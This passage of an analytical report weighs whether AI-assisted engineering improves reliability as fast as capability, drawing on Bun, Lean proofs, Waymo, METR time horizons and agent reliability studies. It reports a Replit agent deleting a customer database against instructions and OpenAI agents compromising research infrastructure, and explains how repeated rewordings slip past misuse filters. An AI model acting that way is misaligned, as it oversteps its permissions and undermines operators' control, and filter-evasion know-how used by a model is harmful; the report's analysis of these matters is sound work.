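More changes also mean more new faults unless AI help lowers the share of changes that introduce them. Bun's record is limited evidence on whether it can. The notes for Bun 1.4.2 describe two regressions introduced by version 1.4.1, which fixed 202 issues. That is about one new fault per 100 repairs, compared with at least 15 per 100 in Adams's figures for IBM.

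If the true figure were that low, Bun's developers could make ten times as many repairs as IBM's and still introduce fewer faults. But the two regressions are only the ones the developers had found and fixed by the next release, while Adams had years of failure reports. Some regressions may not surface for a long time. With the AsyncLocalStorage regression, for example, the code returned the right values and only wasted memory, which is easy to overlook. Bun's developers also chose which faults to call regressions.

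The evidence from Bun is therefore mixed. The language change removed many old faults, but the many AI-written changes introduced new ones that the tests missed. Only crash rates over the same period of use could show whether users now see fewer failures overall.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A formal proof can cover every possible input to a program, while tests try only a limited number, so engineers with a proof don't need the rule of three or billions of hours of operation to support a claim about the program. They write the claim in a precise language, and a proof checker such as Lean confirms that each step follows from the definitions and earlier steps.

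Such proofs are slow to write by hand. The largest recent demonstrations of AI writing them are in mathematics. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it over decades, in roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, rewrote the proof in Lean, producing 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

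The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but Axiom singled out 34 more serious departures from the published record, about one per 440 pages of a proof that experts had relied on for decades. The most substantial involved a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it by another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

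This is the clearest case of AI speeding up all four steps. Lean rejected arguments that didn't work, so nobody had to wait for a failure in use. The agents and staff found out why the arguments failed and wrote new ones, and Lean confirmed the repairs. The errors were also the mathematical equivalent of long-tail failures, since each was rare and few readers would have reached it.

Lean can't confirm that the claim in the file is the claim people meant to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's "natural numbers" include zero. Setting a, b and c to zero gives 0 + 0 = 0, which contradicts the claim. Lean accepts this statement as well formed, but nobody can prove it, so people would discover the mistake when their proof failed.

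The opposite mistake, stating a claim too weakly, is more dangerous because a weaker claim is easier to prove. Xena found that about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code in October 2026 had code that didn't state the main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but someone who heard only that a paper came with "checked" code could easily assume that the main theorem had been checked.

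The definitions that fix the meaning of Axiom's theorem take up about 5,600 lines, which is a lot to read but about 1/7,700 of the length of the proof. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and considers the proof the best evidence that those definitions are right. If a wrong definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof should have failed. This reasoning doesn't rule out a definition loose enough to include things that don't belong.

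The checker can also have faults. Lean had a soundness bug in 2026, the kind of fault that can let a false proof through. Running the checker can require a powerful computer. Xena's author had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Still, a company can rent a bigger computer much faster than it can drive another billion miles.

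### Why a verified controller doesn't make a verified car

Engineers can prove things about programs in the same way, and have done so for small, critical ones such as the operating-system kernel seL4. But a proof covers only the requirements they have written down. Suppose they want to verify a program that sorts a list, and they require only that its output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so they also have to require that the output contain the same items as the input. The difference between what people want and what they have written down is called the specification gap.

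For sorting, two sentences close the gap. For a car they don't. Suppose engineers prove that an automatic braking program always brakes in time to avoid an obstacle ahead. The distance a car needs to stop is:

v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is how quickly they slow the car. At 40 mph, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 7 meters per second squared, the car needs about 26 meters to stop. The engineers prove that the program always triggers the brakes while the car still has at least that much room.

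On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car at only 4 meters per second squared, and the car would need 44 meters to stop. The program would still brake at 26 meters, as proved, and hit the obstacle at about 26 mph. The proof contains no mistake, but its assumption about the road was false. The engineers could assume the worst road they can imagine, but then the car would often brake for things that pose no danger.

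The proof also assumes that the program receives the right distance. That number comes from a neural network that interprets camera and lidar data. Engineers can prove limited facts about a network, such as that small changes to one particular image don't change its answer, but not that it recognizes every pedestrian, including a child behind a parked car, because nobody has a formula for which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian.

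Proof could still have helped with some of Waymo's failures. Engineers could prove that the control software never moves the car while its sensors detect a school bus's extended stop arm. Such a proof might have prevented the January 12 violation, but not the filmed one in Atlanta if, as Waymo said, the car couldn't see the stop sign.

The number of nines such a proof adds depends on what share of the car's failures start in the part it covers. If the control software causes 5% of them, a perfect proof removes that 5%, which adds about 0.02 of a nine. Many of a driverless car's hard failures involve misjudging a situation or what people will do, so engineers still need to observe the car in real traffic to measure how often it does.

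## AI models at the laboratories that use AI most

If AI-assisted engineering improves reliability as quickly as it improves capability, the effect should be easiest to see at the laboratories that build AI models. Their engineers have the strongest AI tools, including unreleased models, and unlike developers of self-driving cars, they can test their product without road trials.

### How much AI speeds up their research

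The most detailed estimate comes from METR, whose staff studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They examined training compute, staffing data, employee surveys and internal results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so an improvement that used to take a year would take a little over six months (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers*, 2026).

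METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. The result surprised them, because in August even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

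A 1.7-fold speed-up of the whole research process requires much more than a 1.7-fold speed-up of coding. Thomas Kwa of METR considers the case where work other than coding can't go any faster. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, even instant coding would then only double output.

There are several reasons to doubt the 1.9 figure. METR didn't run a controlled experiment, and its estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyzes the benchmarks. Including models from other laboratories lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

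Staff surveys are inconclusive. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it gave little weight to the company's survey of how employees used its models. The survey was small and its framing was problematic, and METR's earlier research had found that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated.

Even so, some people close to METR think the evidence shows a large speedup. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" it. Either could be right, because the interval starts at 1.5, which is below the threshold.

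These estimates all measure capability, because they track average scores on tasks with clear answers. There is no matching estimate of the speedup in reliability, and AI seems to help less with some of the work needed to make models reliable. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, without human help, OpenAI's agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users.

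METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations, the tests that laboratories use to find failures and confirm repairs. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models may therefore be better at repairing a failure that a test has exposed than at designing a test that exposes one.

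### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure capability and reliability separately. An average score doesn't distinguish an agent that always fails the same few tasks from one that fails unpredictably, or a formatting mistake from a deleted database. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's working database despite explicit instructions not to.

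The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the model acts as an airline customer service agent that can issue refunds or change bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

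Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers then reworded the requests, made the agent's tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as the names of data fields. They also asked the agent how confident it was after each attempt. From the results they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics measure | Newer models compared with older ones |
|---|---|---|
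| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions, and similar cost and time | Outcomes still vary a lot, with only modest gains |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed formats and reworded requests | Already near the maximum on the first two, with modest gains on rewording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and a combined score | Confidence matches success better, but on GAIA it separates right from wrong less well |
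| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm this does | Markedly fewer violations |

The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and combined predictability scores. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model can do a task in more ways and doesn't always use the same one. Models that reason at length were generally more reliable, but their reliability improved more slowly than their accuracy.

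This looks like strong evidence that reliability is falling further behind, but it depends on an unusual definition. The researchers deliberately removed accuracy from their reliability metrics, so an agent can fail much less often without scoring any higher. The formula for outcome consistency on one task is:

1 - s²/(p(1-p))

Here p is the share of runs that succeed and s² is the variance of the outcomes. When every run either succeeds or fails, the variance is always p(1-p), apart from a small correction for the number of runs. A task therefore gets the highest score if all five runs have the same outcome and the lowest score if they don't, whether one run succeeded or four.

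Suppose an old agent always solves four of ten tasks and never solves the other six. Its accuracy is 40% and its outcome consistency is 100%. A new agent always solves seven of the tasks and solves each of the other three in four out of five runs. Its accuracy is 94%, so the failure rate falls from 60% to 6%, a gain of one nine, but outcome consistency falls to 70%.

Consistency is still worth measuring, because someone who knows which four tasks the old agent can do will never see it fail on them, while the new agent's user has to check its work on three tasks every time. But failure rates on the study's benchmarks fell as accuracy rose, so the study doesn't show that they are falling slowly.

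Two of the three robustness metrics were already near their maximum, so two-ninths of the overall score had little room to rise. The score also leaves out rule violations, which became much rarer and matter most where a failure is dangerous.

The newest models in the study date from late 2025, which is a bigger limitation for judging AI-assisted engineering. Lorica reports that METR thinks factors other than AI assistance probably contributed more to Anthropic's acceleration at that time. The study is therefore best read as a baseline from before AI did much of the laboratories' work. Repeating it with models from late 2026 would be a much better test.

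### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* covers models from late 2026. Its top five models scored about 97% on a single try and 86% when they had to be right on every try. For comparison, a system that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get five answers in a row right 86% of the time.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks measure how well a model can perform at its best but don't show how badly it can perform at its worst. A company could truthfully advertise a benchmark result showing that its model fails on 3% of easy questions, but a customer who relies on the model for such questions several times a day would soon see it fail.

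Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text. More reasoning is one of the easiest ways to raise a model's scores, so here a general improvement in capability leaves a particular kind of failure largely in place.

The exam results come from only one point in time, so we can't tell from them whether the gap between the two figures is shrinking. For that we need a measurement that researchers have repeated on models from several years.

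### Time horizons at 80% and 99%

METR's time horizons come closest. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organization hires skilled people to see how long each task takes, has the agent try each task six times, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the length of the task. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length T is:

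p = 1/(1 + (T/h)^b)

The number b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for T gives the horizon at any success rate:

T(p) = h · (1/p - 1)^(1/b)

At a 50% success rate, the bracket equals 1 and the horizon is h. Suppose the 80% horizon is a fifth of h. The bracket at 80% is 1/4, so 4^(1/b) must equal 5, which makes b about 0.86. At 99%, the bracket is 1/99 and the horizon is about h/207. An agent that can do five-hour tasks half the time could then do tasks of about a minute and a half 99% of the time.

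The table gives the gaps for this value of b. The last two columns use METR's estimates of the 50% horizon's doubling time from *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The estimate is 131 days using models since 2023, and 89 days using only models since 2024.

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Doublings behind | Delay at 131 days per doubling | Delay at 89 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/5 | 2.3 | 10 months | 7 months |
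| 90% | 1/13 | 3.7 | 16 months | 11 months |
| 99% | 1/207 | 7.7 | 33 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | about 1/3,000 | 11.6 | 50 months | 34 months |

As long as b stays the same, the 99% horizon is always 1/207 of the 50% horizon. Whenever one doubles, the other does too, so the 99% horizon grows at the same rate after a fixed delay.

The last two columns also show that if AI-assisted engineering made the 50% horizon double faster without changing b, every other horizon would double faster by the same factor, and the delay would get shorter. Reliability would then speed up as much as capability, at least for tasks like METR's, but this depends on whether b really stays the same.

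### Is the curve getting flatter?

METR says the trends in the 50% and 80% horizons are very similar, and it expects the same at higher success rates. But its more recent estimates suggest that b may have fallen. In the original study, the 50% horizon was four to six times the 80% horizon. For GPT-5.2, from December 2025, METR estimated 6 hours 34 minutes at 50% and 55 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about seven. For Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, it estimated 11 hours 59 minutes and 1 hour 10 minutes, a ratio of about ten.

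Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year before Opus 4.6, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. If that was four to six times its 80% horizon, the 80% horizon was 10 to 15 minutes. Over that year, the 50% horizon would have doubled about every three months and the 80% horizon every four to five months. Both doubling times are shorter than the seven months METR originally found, but the horizon would have grown more slowly at the higher success rate.

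The delay between 50% and 80% reliability still got shorter in months. Opus 4.6 could do 70-minute tasks 80% of the time in February 2026. Agents first did tasks of that length half the time between February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon just below 70 minutes, and April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 had one well above it. The delay was therefore 10 to 12 months, compared with the 14 to 18 months that METR's original figures implied.

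These calculations rely on a few models and on the part of the curve that METR measures worst. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon could have been anywhere from about 3 to 12 hours. If METR has overestimated the newest 50% horizons, the curve looks flatter than it is. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

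*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a member of METR's staff, describes a set of 19 software tasks that would each take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

OpenAI has published estimates of how often agents finish real tasks from its researchers without human intervention, grouped by how long a person would need. We can fit METR's formula to these estimates by treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

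| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied b | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Implied 99% horizon | 31 seconds | 8 seconds |

The first two rows are OpenAI's figures, as The Rundown AI reports them, and the other rows follow from the formula. The 50% horizon grew 2.6 times in seven months, which is a large improvement in capability. The 80% horizon grew only 1.3 times, which fits the idea that reliability is improving more slowly.

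The last row shows the limits of such extrapolations. It implies that OpenAI's agents got worse at tasks that take a few seconds, which is almost certainly false. The result comes from extending a line through two points, both below 50%, up to 99%. OpenAI also warns that its researchers changed which tasks they handed over, so the October tasks may have been harder or easier than the March ones.

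One likely reason for the flat curve is that some real tasks fail whatever their length, because the request was vague or the agent lacked access to something it needed. If 5% of tasks are impossible for these reasons, no agent can reach 99% success, even on short tasks. Better models would then raise success on long tasks but barely change it on short ones, so b would fall even though reliability had not. To raise success on short tasks, engineers would have to fix these causes one at a time, as with any long tail.

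*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a more general criticism using data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the horizons that forecasters derive from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for matching models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's central estimate for OpenAI works out to about 12 minutes, close to the figures in the table. He also finds that the internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast.

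Part of this gap comes from what counts as success. A benchmark task is self-contained and a computer can score it, while a researcher's request depends on what colleagues said last week. OpenAI's November figures also count a task as a failure if a person had to step in, even briefly. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. An agent that needs one correction in a day's work may save its user most of that day, but it couldn't safely run anything dangerous by itself.

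The evidence therefore slightly favors the view that reliability improves at a somewhat slower rate than capability, rather than trailing it by a fixed delay. On METR's tasks, the delay has shrunk in calendar time even if the curve has flattened. In OpenAI's real work, the 80% horizon has barely moved, but that estimate is weak because it rests on two averages from a changing set of tasks.

### How reliable does an agent have to be?

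METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks and the results would depend heavily on any that were broken. By the rule of three, an agent would have to complete 300 tasks of the same length without a failure to show 99% reliability with reasonable confidence. METR has 228 tasks of all lengths. If 1% of them were scored incorrectly, a perfect agent would score only 99%. Nearly half of the original τ-bench tasks had errors.

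When METR reports that an agent always solves a task, it means the agent succeeded in six out of six attempts, which is compatible with a failure rate of more than a third. On tasks that take people between an hour and a half and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. Its 50% horizon therefore reflects which tasks it can do more than how often it fails at a task it can do. Someone who could tell in advance which tasks it always solves would get far more reliable work from it than its average success rate suggests.

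Requiring 99% may also be a mistake. People fail too, and METR bases its task lengths only on people's successful attempts. If skilled people finish 90% of the four-hour tasks they start, an employer choosing between a person and an agent should require 90%. In the earlier table, with b at 0.86, the 90% horizon is 3.7 doublings behind the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is 7.7 behind, so the delay for 90% is less than half as long.

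This is a good argument for work that someone will check anyway, such as most research code, but it is weaker where nobody checks. A person who can't finish a task usually says so, while the Princeton researchers found that newer agents had mostly become worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on GAIA. One employee's mistake also usually affects only that employee's work, but millions of people may use the same model and can all run into the same fault, just as every car in Waymo's fleet had the same problem with school buses.

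Human reliability is also extremely high in some jobs. Vance roughly estimates that about one in 10 billion decisions drivers make is fatal. Using human reliability as the standard makes agents look closer to ready for a four-hour programming task, but not much closer to ready for driving.

### Releases that waited for safeguards

AI models also need to reliably refuse to help with serious crimes, such as attacks on computer systems. Laboratories use programs called filters to try to detect and block dangerous requests. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

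Anthropic, the laboratory where METR measured the fastest progress, has judged that it can't release new models as soon as they are capable enough to sell. We would expect this if AI assistance had sped up capability more than assurance, the work of showing that a system is safe enough to use. The pause costs Anthropic revenue, so it is better evidence than a statement of concern.

But a laboratory could improve its filters faster than ever and still have to pause, because the reliability they need could rise even faster. That requirement depends on what the model behind the filter can do. If a new model makes each successful misuse ten times as harmful, its filter needs another nine of reliability to keep the expected harm the same.

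People also look for ways past filters on purpose. If a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and someone tries 100 different wordings, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. With a filter that blocks 99.9%, the chance is still about 10%, and a person who learns from each refusal would do better. Ordinary use reveals little about this kind of failure, so a long period of public use would add little evidence. The laboratory can instead have AI agents attack its own filters continuously, and AI speeds up this kind of search well. If the agents find no way through, that is still only weak evidence that none exists.

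The decision also depends on how cautious the company chooses to be, so another laboratory with the same filters might have released the same models. The announcement gives neither a failure rate for the filters nor a target, so outsiders can't calculate how far the filters fall short or how quickly Anthropic is improving them.

Waiting for safeguards delayed model training at OpenAI that summer. On July 20, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the computing power used by Astra, its strongest class of models, went to testing the new security measures.

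On August 7, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analyzed fell by another 59%. Researchers moved to other models, whose allocation rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. The missing safeguards held back OpenAI's strongest models, but total training and experimentation stayed almost the same.

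## What the cases share, and whether the lag is structural

This table breaks each of the seven cases into the four steps. Each cell gives the main source of delay in that step and, where this can be determined, whether AI help shortened it.

| Case | Finding | Diagnosing | Repairing | Confirming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's mainframe software (no AI help) | Years of customer use | Programmers | Programmers | More customer use |
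| California's test cars (mostly before AI coding tools) | Takeovers by safety drivers | Engineers replaying takeovers | Engineers | More test miles |
| Waymo's and Tesla's driverless services | Miles, though AI sped up the review of Waymo's recordings | Engineers; effect of AI unknown | Engineers; effect of AI unknown | Millions of miles for injuries, hundreds of millions for deaths |
| Waymo and school buses | Encounters with buses, and other people's cameras | At most 38 days, including writing the repair | 12 days to reach every car | About 20 weeks of school, with an investigation still open |
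| Simulated driving | Computing power; AI helped a lot | Rerunning the scene | Generated training scenes; AI helped | Computing power, then real roads |
| Machine-checkable software | Tests, compilers and attacks; AI helped a lot | Error messages; AI helped a lot | AI helped a lot | Hours or days for what the checks cover, months of use for the rest |
| AI models | Good tests, which AI still designs badly | No public measure | Research and computing power; AI probably helped | Hundreds of correctly scored tasks |

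AI helped most where a computer could check the result. When a step depended on driving in real traffic, AI made each mile more useful, but engineers still had to wait for the miles to accumulate.

### How waiting limits the overall speed-up

Suppose a share w of the time needed to add a nine goes to waiting on the world, for example for miles, users or other people's decisions. AI help makes everything else s times as fast. The waiting still takes w of the original time and the rest now takes (1-w)/s, so the overall speed-up is:

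1/(w + (1-w)/s)

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, says that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole can speed up. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman applies it to academic research, where hiring, peer review and legal agreements between universities take months or years, and AI has so far shortened almost none of them.

The values of w below are only illustrations. The third column assumes that a nine used to take 24 months.

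| Share of time spent waiting (w) | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times as fast | New time per nine | Speed-up if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 6.7 months | 5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 17.5 months | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 21.8 months | 1.1 |

When w is 0.7, making the desk work ten times as fast gives nearly all the possible benefit. Even when w is 0.2, waiting then takes up 71% of the remaining time, so making the desk work 100 times as fast raises the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8.

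In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) makes a similar calculation for commercial aviation, which has to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, convince regulators and retrain pilots. He calls the analysis simplistic and guesses that AI can address 30% of the bottleneck, which would limit the speed-up to about 1.4 times.

Two of the cases give rough values for w. Sumner estimated that people would have needed a year to translate Bun, and the stable release came 98 days after the translation passed the tests. Counting all 98 days as waiting gives a w of 0.21. The true value is probably lower, because some of that time went to new features.

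The school bus failures suggest a much higher w. The latest federal inquiry came 410 days after the first known event, and diagnosing and repairing the first fault took at most 38 of those days. If the other 372 days were all waiting, w would be 0.91, but that is too high because Waymo was also working on other causes. If half of those 372 days were desk work, w was 0.45, and engineers working ten times as fast would have doubled the overall speed.

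The attack on HAWK had a w near zero because a computer could run all of it. Simulated driving could fall almost anywhere in the range, depending on how far engineers can trust the simulator.

The formula treats the waiting, w, as fixed, but a company can reduce it with a larger fleet, a better simulator or an automatic check. The lag is structural if better AI can't keep reducing the waiting and can only reduce the work around it.

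### The argument that reliability must lag

The case for a structural lag has five premises:

1. Once engineers have repaired the frequent failures, the remaining ones are many and individually rare.
2. Finding those failures and confirming the repairs takes exposure.
3. Simulation can't replace exposure, because it covers only what someone can describe.
4. Repairs are imperfect, so each one needs fresh confirmation.
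5. People and regulators set the pace of acceptance, and faster engineering doesn't hurry them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that adoption will stay slow where mistakes have serious consequences. They write that a "capability-reliability gap" recurs. Kapoor also worked with Rabanser and colleagues on the twelve measures of agent reliability.

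Their main opponents are the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI automating AI research within a few years. The forecasters replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

### Could one better model remove many rare failures?

IBM's fault records support the first premise, and so do Waymo's separate recalls for school buses, flooded roads and closed freeway lanes. But failures that look different can have the same cause. If 1,000 equally frequent faults are unrelated, engineers need to make 900 repairs to gain a nine of reliability. If 900 of those faults instead come from poor predictions of what other people will do, one model that predicts better could gain that nine in a single release.

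Technical advances have produced large reliability gains before. Deep neural networks cut Waymo's pedestrian detection errors 100-fold within months, and the Rust compiler rejects whole categories of memory error. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects much more progress of this kind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he says that once AI has automated AI research, many limitations of current systems will "melt away relatively quickly."

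One of those limitations is how much data AI needs. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours. Driving itself therefore doesn't require decades of feedback, and an AI system that learned as efficiently as a person wouldn't need decades either.

This is a good objection to the claim that engineers must meet every rare failure before they can prevent it. It is a weaker objection to the need to confirm that a system is reliable. A teenager who drives passably after 20 hours has shown capability, but new drivers crash much more often than experienced ones. An examiner can license a learner after a short test because society knows how millions of earlier learners went on to drive. A new AI model has no such record, and it may drive well in most situations but fail in some that no human driver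 would find difficult.

A new model can also introduce new faults. If it removes 900 of 1,000 old faults but adds 100, it has 200 faults instead of 100, and its developers have to find the new ones from scratch.

### Exposure grows, but so does the harm

The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that ChatGPT had a few hundred million conversations a day. At 300 million, a failure that occurs once in a billion conversations would appear about every three days. By the rule of three, ten days without a failure would be good evidence that the rate was below one in a billion, as long as every failure was detected.

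Growth also helps self-driving car companies. Waymo might need almost 12 years to reach its next nine at its mid-2026 pace of driving, but only a little over three if its mileage doubled every year from then on. Faster coding alone couldn't save nearly as much time.

So the second premise isn't a good reason to expect slow progress in every product. It matters most for systems that people use rarely or in small numbers. A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, for example, might operate for decades without facing a real emergency, and adding users isn't an option.

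Safety also limits how fast exposure can grow for dangerous products. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved in a loop in which a better system could practice in more realistic conditions, producing better data and then a better system. AlphaZero needed a few hours, but the cars took over two decades because safety limited how much companies could scale up each round.

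We can work out the effect of this limit with a simple model. Suppose the failure rate falls in proportion to total use, so that after t miles it is c/t. The number of failures while use grows from t to 10t is the integral of c/t over those miles:

c · ln(10) ≈ 2.3c

Every nine therefore requires the same number of failures, however many miles it takes. If c is 10, that number is 23. If the public and regulators will tolerate ten serious failures a year before they stop the service, the company can expand only as fast as its failure rate falls, and each nine takes 2.3 years.

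In this model, faster coding shortens the 2.3 years only if it lowers c. If AI tools removed half the faults, rare and frequent alike, before the cars drove, c would halve and each nine would take about 14 months. Learning from near misses would also lower c.

In the model, the lag is structural in one respect, because a system has to cause some harm, or come close to it, before exposure can reveal the remaining faults. But the model doesn't determine how large c must be, and AI help could make c much smaller.

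### Mistakes that more tests don't reveal

AlphaZero could learn by simulation alone because the rules of chess describe everything that can happen in a game. The third premise is that roads and hospitals have no complete set of rules to put into a simulator. World models weaken this premise because engineers no longer have to describe every event by hand.

The harder problem is that a test can differ from reality without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the medical records company Epic that predicted which patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well on the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

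The tool's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. On past records, it could therefore score well by learning which patients doctors had already diagnosed. But a doctor who needs an early warning hasn't prescribed the antibiotics yet. Running the tool on ten times as many past records would have made the company more confident in a wrong estimate of how well the tool worked.

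An AI reviewer might have caught this mistake by checking when each listed input becomes available, which doesn't require treating any patients. Narayanan and Kapoor expect auditing methods to improve. AI can therefore help make tests more realistic as well as more numerous, but engineers still need some real use to learn how well the tests predict what happens in practice.

Drug development raises the same question. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) ask what prevents drugs from being tested in computer models instead of in people. They treat the length of clinical trials as something to study and shorten, which is more optimistic than the premise that simulation can't replace exposure.

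### Bad repairs matter mainly because they restart the clock

Recent problems at Waymo are evidence that repairs are imperfect. School bus violations continued after its November 2025 update, and it issued two recalls in 2026 over closed freeways, the second in November after its cars entered closed lanes 11 times. Waymo had no final repair when it filed the second recall and was temporarily keeping its cars off freeways (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). If some of the 11 entries came after the first freeway repair, that repair didn't cover every kind of closure.

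Imperfect repairs don't add much work, though. If each repair introduces q new faults on average, removing N faults takes N/(1-q) repairs. Removing 1,000 faults would take 1,176 repairs at IBM's rate of 15%, and 1,010 at the 1% suggested by Bun's early record. Even that large an improvement in repair quality would therefore save only about 14% of the repairs.

The larger burden is in confirming reliability, because the risk of new faults means that miles driven before an update don't count in full after it. The fourth premise is thus a weak reason for a lag by itself, but it greatly increases the exposure needed. Automatic checks could also weaken this premise faster than the others, since rerunning every past failure after each change takes only computing power.

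### Who decides when a system is good enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor offer evidence on acceptance from their collection of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children. Most of these systems used decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked inputs. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because it is harder to anticipate how a complex model will behave in every condition. Regulators such as the U.S. Food and Drug Administration, which supervises medical devices, often enforce these safety limits.

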